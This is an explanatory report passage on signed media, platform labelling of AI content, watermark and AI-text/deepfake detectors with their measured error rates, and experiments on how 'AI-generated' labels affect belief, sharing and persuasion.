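A digital camera's sensor turns light into electrical charges, and a converter turns those into numbers. Kherraz proposes adding a chip just after the converter to sign the numbers before any other software could change them. The camera would then attach the signature to a C2PA record so that later edits could be added to the chain. A similar chip in a microphone could sign sound, much as Berisha's team proposed to the FTC. Camera makers are fewer and easier to regulate than AI developers, and Kherraz expects them to welcome a way to prove that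 their customers' pictures are real.

Honest photographers would want to keep the signature, like the parties to the legal documents described earlier. Signing can also expose some deceptions that don't involve AI, which an AI watermark can't do. If the signed record included the time and place, a viewer could see that a photo supposedly from today's war was taken in a different war ten years ago.

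Kherraz acknowledges several difficulties:

- **Edits.** Most people crop, brighten or compress their pictures, and phones process them automatically. Viewers would need an easy way to compare the edited version with the original.
- **Privacy.** If each camera had its own key, someone could collect pictures signed with that key and work out who took them. This could endanger a journalist working under a hostile government.
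- **Stolen keys.** Sharing one key among many cameras would protect privacy, but a single stolen key would then cast doubt on all of their pictures. Kherraz's preferred compromise is to give each camera a set of keys and have it choose one at random for each picture.

The transition to signed media may be harder still. An eyewitness with an older phone couldn't sign pictures, so for years a missing signature would be weak evidence that a picture was fake. A newsroom that rejected every unsigned video would lose a lot of genuine footage. Signing would help sooner where an institution controls the equipment, such as a news agency that gives its photographers approved cameras.

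### What platforms do with the marks they receive

For a label to appear on a social media post, the AI tool has to mark the file, the mark has to survive the upload, and the platform has to read it and show a notice. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this process in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content.

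The platforms labelled only 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the tool in its own app. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC (2026), the body that sets technical standards for news media, examined the results and explained many of the failures:

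| Platform | Share labelled | Results by AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| **LinkedIn** | 67% | Recognised Google and OpenAI content, missed Meta's |
| **Pinterest** | 67% | Recognised OpenAI and Meta content, missed Google's |
| **YouTube** | About half | Recognised OpenAI content, missed Meta's |
| **TikTok** | About a third | Missed Meta's content |
| **Instagram** | 14% (15 of 105) | Recognised some of Meta's content |

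The companies recorded the use of AI in different places. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA record, while Meta put it in an older metadata field. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the older field, and Instagram seemed to read only the older field. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. IPTC recommends that AI tools write the information in both places.

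Indicator was posting content from three large companies and wanted the platforms to notice it, so these failures have little to do with cryptography or attackers. The earlier fraud example used a combined detection rate of 40%, assuming that half of AI material carried a mark and that defenders detected 80% of those marks. Three of the five platforms exceeded 40% in March, but TikTok and Instagram fell short even with a cooperative user.

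The problems are also fixable. Every platform except Instagram did better in March than in October, and Google had begun to attach C2PA records more consistently. YouTube has since said it will label AI-generated videos automatically, whether or not their creators disclose the use of AI. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, the label will not affect recommendations or whether creators can earn money. That fits Wittenberg and colleagues' advice that a process label should be neutral, though how viewers respond to such labels is a separate question.

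### Who can check for a mark

Most public tools check images, audio or video, while access to text detectors is much more restricted. A site run by the European Broadcasting Union reviewed several of the public tools after a series of launches in summer 2026 (EBU, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains who can use the company's two tools.

| Tool | What it checks | Who can use it |
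|---|---|---|
| **Google SynthID** | Images, audio and video from Google's AI | Anyone, through Gemini |
| **OpenAI Verify** | Images and audio from OpenAI's models | Anyone |
| **Meta's detector** | Images, audio and video from Meta's AI | Anyone |
| **TikTok's detector** | Images and video from ByteDance's AI tools | Anyone, as a preview |
| **Claude Content Checker** | Signed metadata on files from Claude | Anyone |
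| **Claude text detector** | Watermarks in Claude's text | Approved organisations, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies |
| **OpenAI text detector** | Watermarks in OpenAI's text | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

OpenAI restricts access to its text detector because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. This should reduce false accusations, but it also prevents most people who receive a suspicious message from checking it for a watermark. OpenAI adds the watermark by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, where the law requires marking. Customers in any country who use OpenAI's API, the interface for building its models into other software, can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, saying it does not yet have a durable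 way to limit it by region.

Public detectors don't always work. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies that offer AI tools for making images, video or audio. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the rest, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own AI tool. EBU also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after a routine edit.

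A fact-checker with a suspicious video may have to try several of these tools, because each company's detector is built mainly to recognise that company's own marks. For text, Puccetti proposes a central service that would first look for signed metadata and then send the passage to each participating company's detector, so fact-checkers would not have to guess which model to test for. The service would depend on companies choosing to take part, and a negative result would not rule out models from companies that didn't.

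## Detectors that infer origin from the content

Unlike a watermark, an AI detector needs no help from the company whose model may have produced a passage. The best commercial text detectors now rarely flag human writing by mistake, but the share of AI text they catch ranges from about a fifth to nearly all, depending on the model and the prompt. Published video detectors do little better than guessing on video from the newest generators.

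### From predictable wording to trained classifiers

Language models favour likely words, so their text tends to look unsurprising to another language model. Early detectors relied on this. They ran a passage through a model of their own and calculated its perplexity:

*perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it) )*

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the detector's model gave to each one. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4; at one in twenty, it would be 20. Detectors treated low perplexity as a sign that AI had written the text. Some also measured "burstiness", which is how much the text's predictability varies from one part to another.

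Plain human writing is predictable too. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors classified more than half of the essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

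A second family of detectors compares the probabilities from two models, or examines how probabilities behave around the chosen words. Binoculars, for example, divides a passage's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are under another. This helps to separate unusual wording from an unusual subject. Most current commercial products belong to a third family, classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Developers often match each human passage with an AI passage on the same subject, so that the classifier learns differences in style rather than topic. Pangram, a commercial classifier, is also trained repeatedly on the human texts it is most likely to mistake for AI text.

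In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared the three families by running 13 publicly available detectors, at their standard settings, on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. The four detectors that measured predictability each flagged more than 99% of the manuscripts, while Binoculars flagged almost none. A classifier built to recognise GPT-2, a 2019 model, flagged 93%.

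The researchers also tested versions of the same manuscripts that professional editors had polished. Editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The authors and the content had not changed, so both detectors were responding to style.

### Error rates on text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. Four AI models wrote a counterpart to each. With each detector's threshold set to the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Pangram and GPTZero missed less than 3% of each model's text, but Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus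 4.

That last figure depends heavily on the threshold. When the researchers tuned the thresholds to each genre in their test, which makes a detector look better than it is, Originality.ai missed less than 5% in every genre. They suggest that an institution decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, then set the threshold to match. A university that feared false accusations might choose 0.5% and accept more misses.

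Short AI texts were harder to detect. GPTZero missed 13% of product reviews under 50 words written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Pangram missed 1.5%. After StealthGPT, a tool sold for disguising AI text, rewrote the AI passages, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught most of them.

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on passages of about 500 words. The human-written sample was 495 passages by 99 established authors, all from before 2022. Three newer models wrote some passages from a simple prompt. For others, they read five samples of an author's work and tried to copy the style.

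| Detector | Human passages flagged | Simple-prompt AI missed | Style-copying AI missed | Style-copying AI missed, science only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pangram** | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| **GPTZero** | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| **Originality.ai** | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

A person can get a model to copy a style with one prompt and a few samples, so it takes little skill to improve their chances of escaping detection. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were passages of fiction.

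A low false positive rate can hide a high miss rate, as The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* points out about a test that used human-written texts. A detector that never flagged anything would have earned a perfect score on that test.

### Real archives and new models

Institutions can measure a detector's false positive rate on documents they received before ChatGPT was available. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, did this with applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

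Detectors therefore need not have the bias that Liang's team found in 2023, though Park and colleagues show that it persists in older tools that anyone can still download. It may also persist in short texts. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper adds that detectors may make similar mistakes with autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

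A detector's false positive rate can be much higher on web pages than on a benchmark. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests the detector was reacting to page templates. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

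The release of a new AI model can also make detectors suddenly miss AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal, then trained detectors on the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still caught at least 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 of the 20 newer models. But they caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had shifted most from their predecessors'.

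Retraining helped, but it involved a trade-off between false positives and missed AI text. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all the AI-generated abstracts but flagged 12% of human ones. A single detector trained on the output of all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, the same version that missed none of Epoch AI's simple-prompt passages. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. This was probably a harder test, because the rewrites were short and formal, and the models built each one from a summary of a scientist's own text. It is also closer to the way many researchers use AI.

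### Images, audio and video

A camera sensor leaves a faint grain in every photograph. Image generators leave different patterns, sometimes repeating ones too fine to see. Detectors look for these traces and for physical mistakes, such as shadows that don't match the position of the light. A face swap may leave a seam where the new face meets the original head. Audio detectors examine pitch, timing and frequencies that speech software reproduces imperfectly.

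Some video detectors score individual frames and average the scores. Others look for changes between frames, such as unnatural movement around the mouth. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors of both kinds on five-second silent clips of people speaking in public. Of these clips, 271 were real and 2,420 came from seven recent generators.

Shykula and colleagues measured how often a detector would give a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The nine detectors did so 76% to 94% of the time on an earlier collection of face swaps and talking heads, but 44% to 70% of the time on the new clips. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and a fully generated clip has no seam between altered and original footage for them to detect.

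These were academic models that did not use sound, so the result does not show how well commercial products would do. Newer training data might also restore some of the lost accuracy, as it did for text. But anyone who relies on a detector's score from an older benchmark could badly overestimate its accuracy.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The share of its flags that are right depends on the base rate:

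*share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)*

Here *b* is the share of documents that AI wrote, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. For 10,000 documents:

| AI-written share | AI documents flagged | Human documents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 190 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | 66% |
| **24%** | 2,280 of 2,400 | 76 of 7,600 | 97% |
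| **50%** | 4,750 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 99% |

The middle row uses Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the share of web pages that contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. At a share of 2%, a third of the flags would be false accusations.

The best commercial detectors have greatly reduced this problem. At Pangram's rate of 1 false positive in 5,000, the top row would contain about 2 false flags instead of 98, and 99% of the flags would be right. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its position paper track with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the track) without review. If position papers resemble journal abstracts, chance errors would explain at most one or two of those rejections.

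Few users know a detector's false positive rate for their own material. On the bilingual web pages it was 28.5% rather than 1%. If AI had written a fifth of such pages and the detector caught 95% of them, fewer than half of its flags would be right. The risk of a false flag also grows with repeated checks. At a 1% false positive rate per essay, a student who submits 40 essays has a one in three chance of at least one false flag, assuming that the errors are independent.

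A dispute about one text is even harder to settle, because nobody knows what base rate to use for a particular writer. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story. The organisers put the story under review. Its author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues knew of no conclusive finding when they described the case.

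### Why a correct flag may not reveal harm

A detector whose flags are 99% right can still fail the separation test, like the perfect detector in the mail filter example. If 1% of both the AI-written and the human-written documents in the bottom row were fraudulent, 48 of the 4,800 flagged documents would be fraudulent, the same rate as among the unflagged documents, and a reader who avoided flagged documents would be no safer.

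Most AI text is probably ordinary. Visokay and colleagues found that 79% of the recent growth in AI text on the web came from the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A person can also write a false rumour or a threatening message without AI. A detector's flag is most useful when the use of AI is itself the issue, as in an exam that forbids it.

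### Text with more than one author

Many documents have no single origin for a detector to find. Germani and Spitale describe *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published under an invented name. Colamedici later said that he had mixed passages from ChatGPT and Claude into his own writing, editing as he went, and that nobody could now tell who wrote what.

Detectors measure different things, so they disagree about texts that people write with AI models. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 258 such essays and scientific texts, in which the models had typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. The open version of Pangram flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%. Either result could be defensible, depending on how much AI involvement a rule allows.

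Some products offer a "mixed" verdict, but in the admissions study, counting mixed and less confident verdicts as AI use raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay about tenfold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building and testing detectors for a specific use, because the same essay can break a ban on any AI help but not a ban on wholly generated work. It found that even Pangram had high false positive rates under some definitions of AI text.

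### What people can tell without software

Most people are bad at telling whether content was made by AI. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy was generally close to chance. People did better with voices than with images, and better with images than with text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of news written by humans and news written by AI.

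Familiarity with language models helps some readers recognize AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy, while training raised other readers' accuracy to only about 55%. Suspicion may help too. In one small study in Ramos's review, people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those without a warning.

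Calls like the one Deborah Del Mastro received give the victim no reason to think of AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. It may be easier to notice something odd about an unfamiliar voice than to doubt one that seems to belong to a relative.

AI-generated video is becoming harder to tell from real video. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that people classified 60% of clips correctly and often mistook real nature footage for AI. In the DF26 study, viewers identified 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, although Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% figure near chance. Their suspicions would still be of little use on a platform where 1% of clips were fake, because only about 2% of the clips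 they suspected would actually be fake.

Groups may be better than individuals at detecting AI-generated media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites evidence that people and software make different mistakes, and that crowds can improve when they see a detector's result.

People can still act on suspicion without a detector. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not use one, but its staff picked out the AI-written essay in a pair about 70% of the time. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected, including some written by humans, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

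### Detectors and watermarks compared

| | AI detector | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Any model's output, including open-weight models, but new models and unusual styles may escape | Only output from providers that add one, and only where the content leaves room for it |
| **False positives** | Developers must measure them on human work, and the rate can change with the material | The scoring rule largely determines the rate in advance |
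| **Misses** | Rise with new models, copied styles and, for some products, disguising tools | Rise with short passages, predictable wording and later edits |
| **Provider's cooperation** | Not required, though developers need samples of each new model's output | Required to add the mark and usually to check for it |

The difference in false positives matters most when someone faces an accusation. A watermark's key assigns its scores at random, so a human writer's style should have almost no effect on the chance of a false positive unless the text is very repetitive. A detector's error rate, however, comes from whatever human writing its developers happened to test. A flagged writer also cannot check how the detector reached its result, whereas they could check a matching passage in a plagiarism report.

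Detectors cover more cases than watermarks do, because a fraudster who chooses a model without a watermark still gets output with a style that a detector can look for. But detectors still depend partly on the providers. Nakajima and Mizuno left Claude out of their study because of Anthropic's requirements for using its output, and a detector's developers could face the same obstacle.

EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that when a company keeps its watermark detector secret, people may have to send the company private messages to have them checked. A commercial AI detector that runs on its maker's servers creates the same privacy problem, because users have to send the maker any message they want checked.

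## What AI labels do to the people who see them

Most people never run a detector or read a file's metadata. If they learn about a file's origin at all, it is usually from a process label such as "AI-generated". In experiments, these labels make people somewhat less likely to believe what a fake picture shows. They have little effect on whether people say they would share it, and in a direct test they did not make AI-written arguments less persuasive. Labels can also make people doubt true posts and slightly increase their trust in unlabelled ones.

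### Four effects that a label could have

Suppose someone posts an AI-generated picture of a flooded high street, writes that the river burst its banks last night, and calls for better flood defences. An "AI-generated" label could make viewers conclude that the picture isn't a real photograph. It could also make them doubt that there was a flood, reduce their support for flood defences, or make them less willing to share the post.

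Researchers distinguish between believing that an image is authentic, believing the claim it illustrates, being persuaded, and being willing to share it. An AI label gives direct information only about the image's authenticity. If a flood really happened, a viewer who rejects the news after learning that the picture of it is fake ends up worse informed. Sharing doesn't always depend on belief either, because people pass on pictures they know are fake if they find them funny.

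### Misleading pictures

In their 2025 follow-up to the policy brief on labels, Wittenberg and colleagues ran two online experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels below the picture. Participants first rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its main claims.

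The first experiment, in October 2023, used labels modelled on those of real platforms. The second, in December 2023, tested a notice about how the picture was made, a notice that it "could mislead people", and combinations of the two. The table gives the main effects on belief, expressed in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. The last column converts these effects into shares of people, assuming answers follow a bell curve, with 50% meaning that the label had no effect.

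| Label | Experiment | Change in belief | Labelled viewers who believed less than the typical unlabelled viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"AI-Generated"** | First | −0.14 | 56% |
| **"False"** | First | −0.23 | 59% |
| **"Manipulated"** | First | −0.27 | 61% |
| **Altered and misleading** | Second | −0.28 | 61% |
| **AI-generated and misleading** | Second | −0.34 | 63% |

Every label reduced belief slightly. The "AI-generated" label described only how the picture was made, but it worked partly because people drew a further conclusion from it. On average, those who saw it reported that it helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true.

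The same label barely changed people's stated willingness to share, lowering it by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. Both results could easily be due to chance. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) similarly reports that users found more detailed labels on AI images clearer and more trustworthy, but that these labels did not reduce engagement.

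That may suit a platform that wants a neutral label for how content was made, but a platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake picture would also need to do something else.

### Process labels and harm labels compared

The first experiment gives some support to harm labels. "Manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did, though the smaller gap between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. All three labels that did not mention AI also reduced people's willingness to share or like the post. In the second experiment, the effects on engagement were smaller, and many were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

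In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found no difference between the effects of "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels on belief. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users a series of posts and asked whether the events in the pictures had really happened. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and the "Misleading" label by 0.28. However, the small print under "Misleading" also disclosed that AI had generated the picture, so the experiment can't show how a label that warned only that the post was misleading would have done.

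Wittenberg and colleagues found that a label combining the two messages reduced a picture's credibility by less than the sum of their separate effects. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people may take any label as a general sign to be careful and pay little attention to its exact words.

Harm labels have at most a modest advantage over AI labels in their effect on belief, and their wider coverage may matter more. But the experiments used pictures that fact-checkers had already examined, so they did not include the hard step of establishing that a post is misleading.

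### Why an argument can survive a label

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested written arguments instead of pictures. In 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author.

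The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet they changed their minds about as much as people who saw no label, with a difference of 0.11 points. Allowing for sampling error, the label might have weakened the messages by nearly 2 points, but probably not by more. It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

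One explanation is that pictures and arguments persuade in different ways. A photograph is evidence of a flood because a camera had to be there to take it. Once viewers learn that software generated the picture, it gives them no reason to think the flood happened. But readers can judge an argument's reasons without knowing who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point about their own messages, which relied on logic and evidence. They suspect that a label might weaken a personal or emotional appeal more.

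Many arguments also depend on facts that readers can't check, and the author's reliability should matter for those. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages and described the AI as an expert, so their result may not apply when the label doesn't call the AI an expert and the text still contains errors.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a blunter label on 3,861 adults in Britain. They were given an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page, and half of them saw a note at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for the policy. The sample was drawn at random from British addresses,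 so it is more representative than the volunteer panels in most of these studies.

Readers can therefore trust a text less and still end up with the same opinion of the policy. Someone who spreads AI-written propaganda would lose little influence if a platform labelled it as such, provided its arguments were persuasive on their own.

### Fake videos that still persuade after a warning

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that a fake video confession often still influences viewers who know it is fake. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer appear to confess to eating meat. Some participants first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake, and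 in the second experiment others saw a general warning that deepfakes exist.

The table shows how many people in the second and third experiments judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official, deepfake** | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| **Official, real recording** | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| **Influencer, deepfake** | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
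| **Influencer, real recording** | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warnings helped a lot, but about half of the people who saw one before a deepfake still relied on the video. When background noise hid the official's confession, only 10.4% thought him guilty on the basis of the video. Disbelief in the warning only partly explains why people still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

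The warnings also lowered belief in guilt when the recording was real. In the official's case, even the general warning had this effect, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings for this reason.

These experiments were small, with 34 to 60 participants behind each figure in the table. The people in the videos were also characters in a story, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot. If they did, the results exaggerate how much a flagged deepfake could damage a real person.

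A larger follow-up reached a similar result, though again with an invented case. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a politician as the driver. Some viewers also saw a warning that the video was probably a deepfake and its content probably false. The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw the warning still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who had only read about the accident.

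The second experiment also varied the introduction to the witness, presenting her as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even a warning combined with the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story, so when a warning takes away their only answer to who was driving without offering another, they go back to it. A correction might work better if it also named the real driver.

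### What happens to posts without a label

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested whether labels make unlabelled posts seem more credible. They showed each participant twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. In the groups that saw labels, three of the six AI pictures were labelled. On a scale from 0 to 100, labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 9.1 points and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 1.9.

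Part of that increase is welcome, since many of the unlabelled pictures were real. Belief rose by 2.4 points for the real photographs and by 1.1 points for the unlabelled AI pictures, though the second rise could be due to chance. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Partial labelling therefore does seem to make people trust unlabelled content more, but how much it does so for unlabelled AI pictures is uncertain.

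Partial labelling is also what people meet in practice. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in a sample of posts. The German figures give a rough idea of what labels achieve at that rate. Take three misleading AI pictures, one with a label and two without:

| Change in belief, in points | Using the average for all unlabelled pictures | Using the figure for unlabelled AI pictures |
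|---|---|---|
| **One labelled picture** | −9.1 | −9.1 |
| **Two unlabelled pictures** | +3.8 | +2.2 |
| **Total** | −5.3 | −6.9 |
| **Average per picture** | −1.8 | −2.3 |

Labelling all three would have reduced the total by 27.3 points, so labelling a third of them brings only about a fifth to a quarter of the full benefit. On these figures, labels would do more harm than good among misleading AI pictures if platforms labelled fewer than 17% of them, or fewer than 11% using the lower estimate.

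The calculation assumes that people see the three pictures equally often and would find them equally convincing without labels. It also assumes that people respond to labels on a third of AI pictures the same way they did in the experiment, where half were labeled. The assumption that the pictures are equally convincing is the most doubtful, because the fakes that platforms miss may include the most carefully made ones.

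The calculation also omits misleading pictures made without AI, which never get a label if the labeling is accurate. If belief in each of those also rose by 1.9 points, three of them would cancel the benefit in the first column. They may be far more common than that on real platforms, given the finding cited earlier that only about 1% of content flagged as misleading is AI-generated. But labels would then be rare, whereas a quarter of the posts in the German experiment had one. Nobody has shown that an occasional label has the same effect on the posts around it.

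### What happens to true posts

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested true and false claims with both kinds of picture. Their 1,354 participants rated news posts, and the effects of labelling were different in each case:

| | AI-generated picture, labelled | Human-made picture, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| **False claim** | People believed it less | People believed it more |
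| **True claim** | People were more hesitant to believe it | No side effect reported in the study's summary |

Labels helped with the first kind of false post but did harm with the second. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* matches the result for true claims: labels lowered people's belief in posts and willingness to share them even when the claims were true. If a news site illustrates an accurate story with an AI picture and discloses it, some readers may believe the story less.

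A label that lowers belief in true and false posts by the same amount does not help people tell them apart, even if it identifies AI pictures accurately. It would still be useful where most posts with AI pictures are false.

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang report that an AI label made people trust accurate health posts less and false ones more. In spring 2024 they showed 433 people in China eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. GPT-4 had written all of them, four accurate and four based on debunked rumours. The label was a red notice stating that AI had generated the content. It lowered trust in the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

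Lin and Zhang suggest that some readers see machines as objective, which makes false claims seem more factual, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less convincing. They note that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in Western countries. A simpler possibility is that the notice just made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people already found credible and false ones that people already doubted, so ratings of both would then have moved towards the middle of the scale.

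The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (Li and Yang, 2024) also tested labels on accurate and inaccurate text and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share, according to a summary by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Together, the studies give good evidence that labels on AI pictures can reduce belief in true posts, but only weak evidence that labels on AI text make false posts more believable.

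### From surveys to real feeds

Labels may well have smaller effects on real platforms than in these studies. Nearly all the results come from people answering questions about posts that researchers chose for them, and a user scrolling through a feed has less reason to look at a label. Even in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, where people saw a single post, some said they had missed the label at first. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, which few platforms would do.

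People may also act differently than they intend. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) measured a choice instead of an intention. In the study, 2,870 British adults saw a news article with either a real photograph or a closely matched AI picture, with or without a credit or label, and could then sign up for the publisher's newsletter. Sign-up rates ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups, and neither the AI picture nor the label made a significant difference.

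Many of those readers were wrong about what they had seen. When the real photograph had no credit, 47% thought it was AI-generated, and crediting the photographer lowered this only to 43%. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. But the researchers asked about the picture after the sign-up decision, so some readers who disliked the article may have been quicker to suspect AI.

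Small average effects, whether benefits or side effects, could still matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The averages may also not represent the people most at risk. Participants in the German study had an average age of 31 and strong internet skills, and fewer than 1% were 65 or older.

The public has become much more familiar with AI since many of these experiments took place. In mid-2024, 53% of the people Wang and colleagues asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. Giving half of the participants a short explanation of the technology before the article weakened the label's effect on perceived accuracy, although the researchers had expected to strengthen it. This suggests that labels could become less effective as AI becomes more familiar. However, the 2025 German study found a larger effect for "AI-generated" (0.27 standard deviations)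 than the first American experiment did in 2023 (0.14). The two studies also used different pictures and questions in different countries, so we can't tell from them whether people are becoming more or less responsive to labels.

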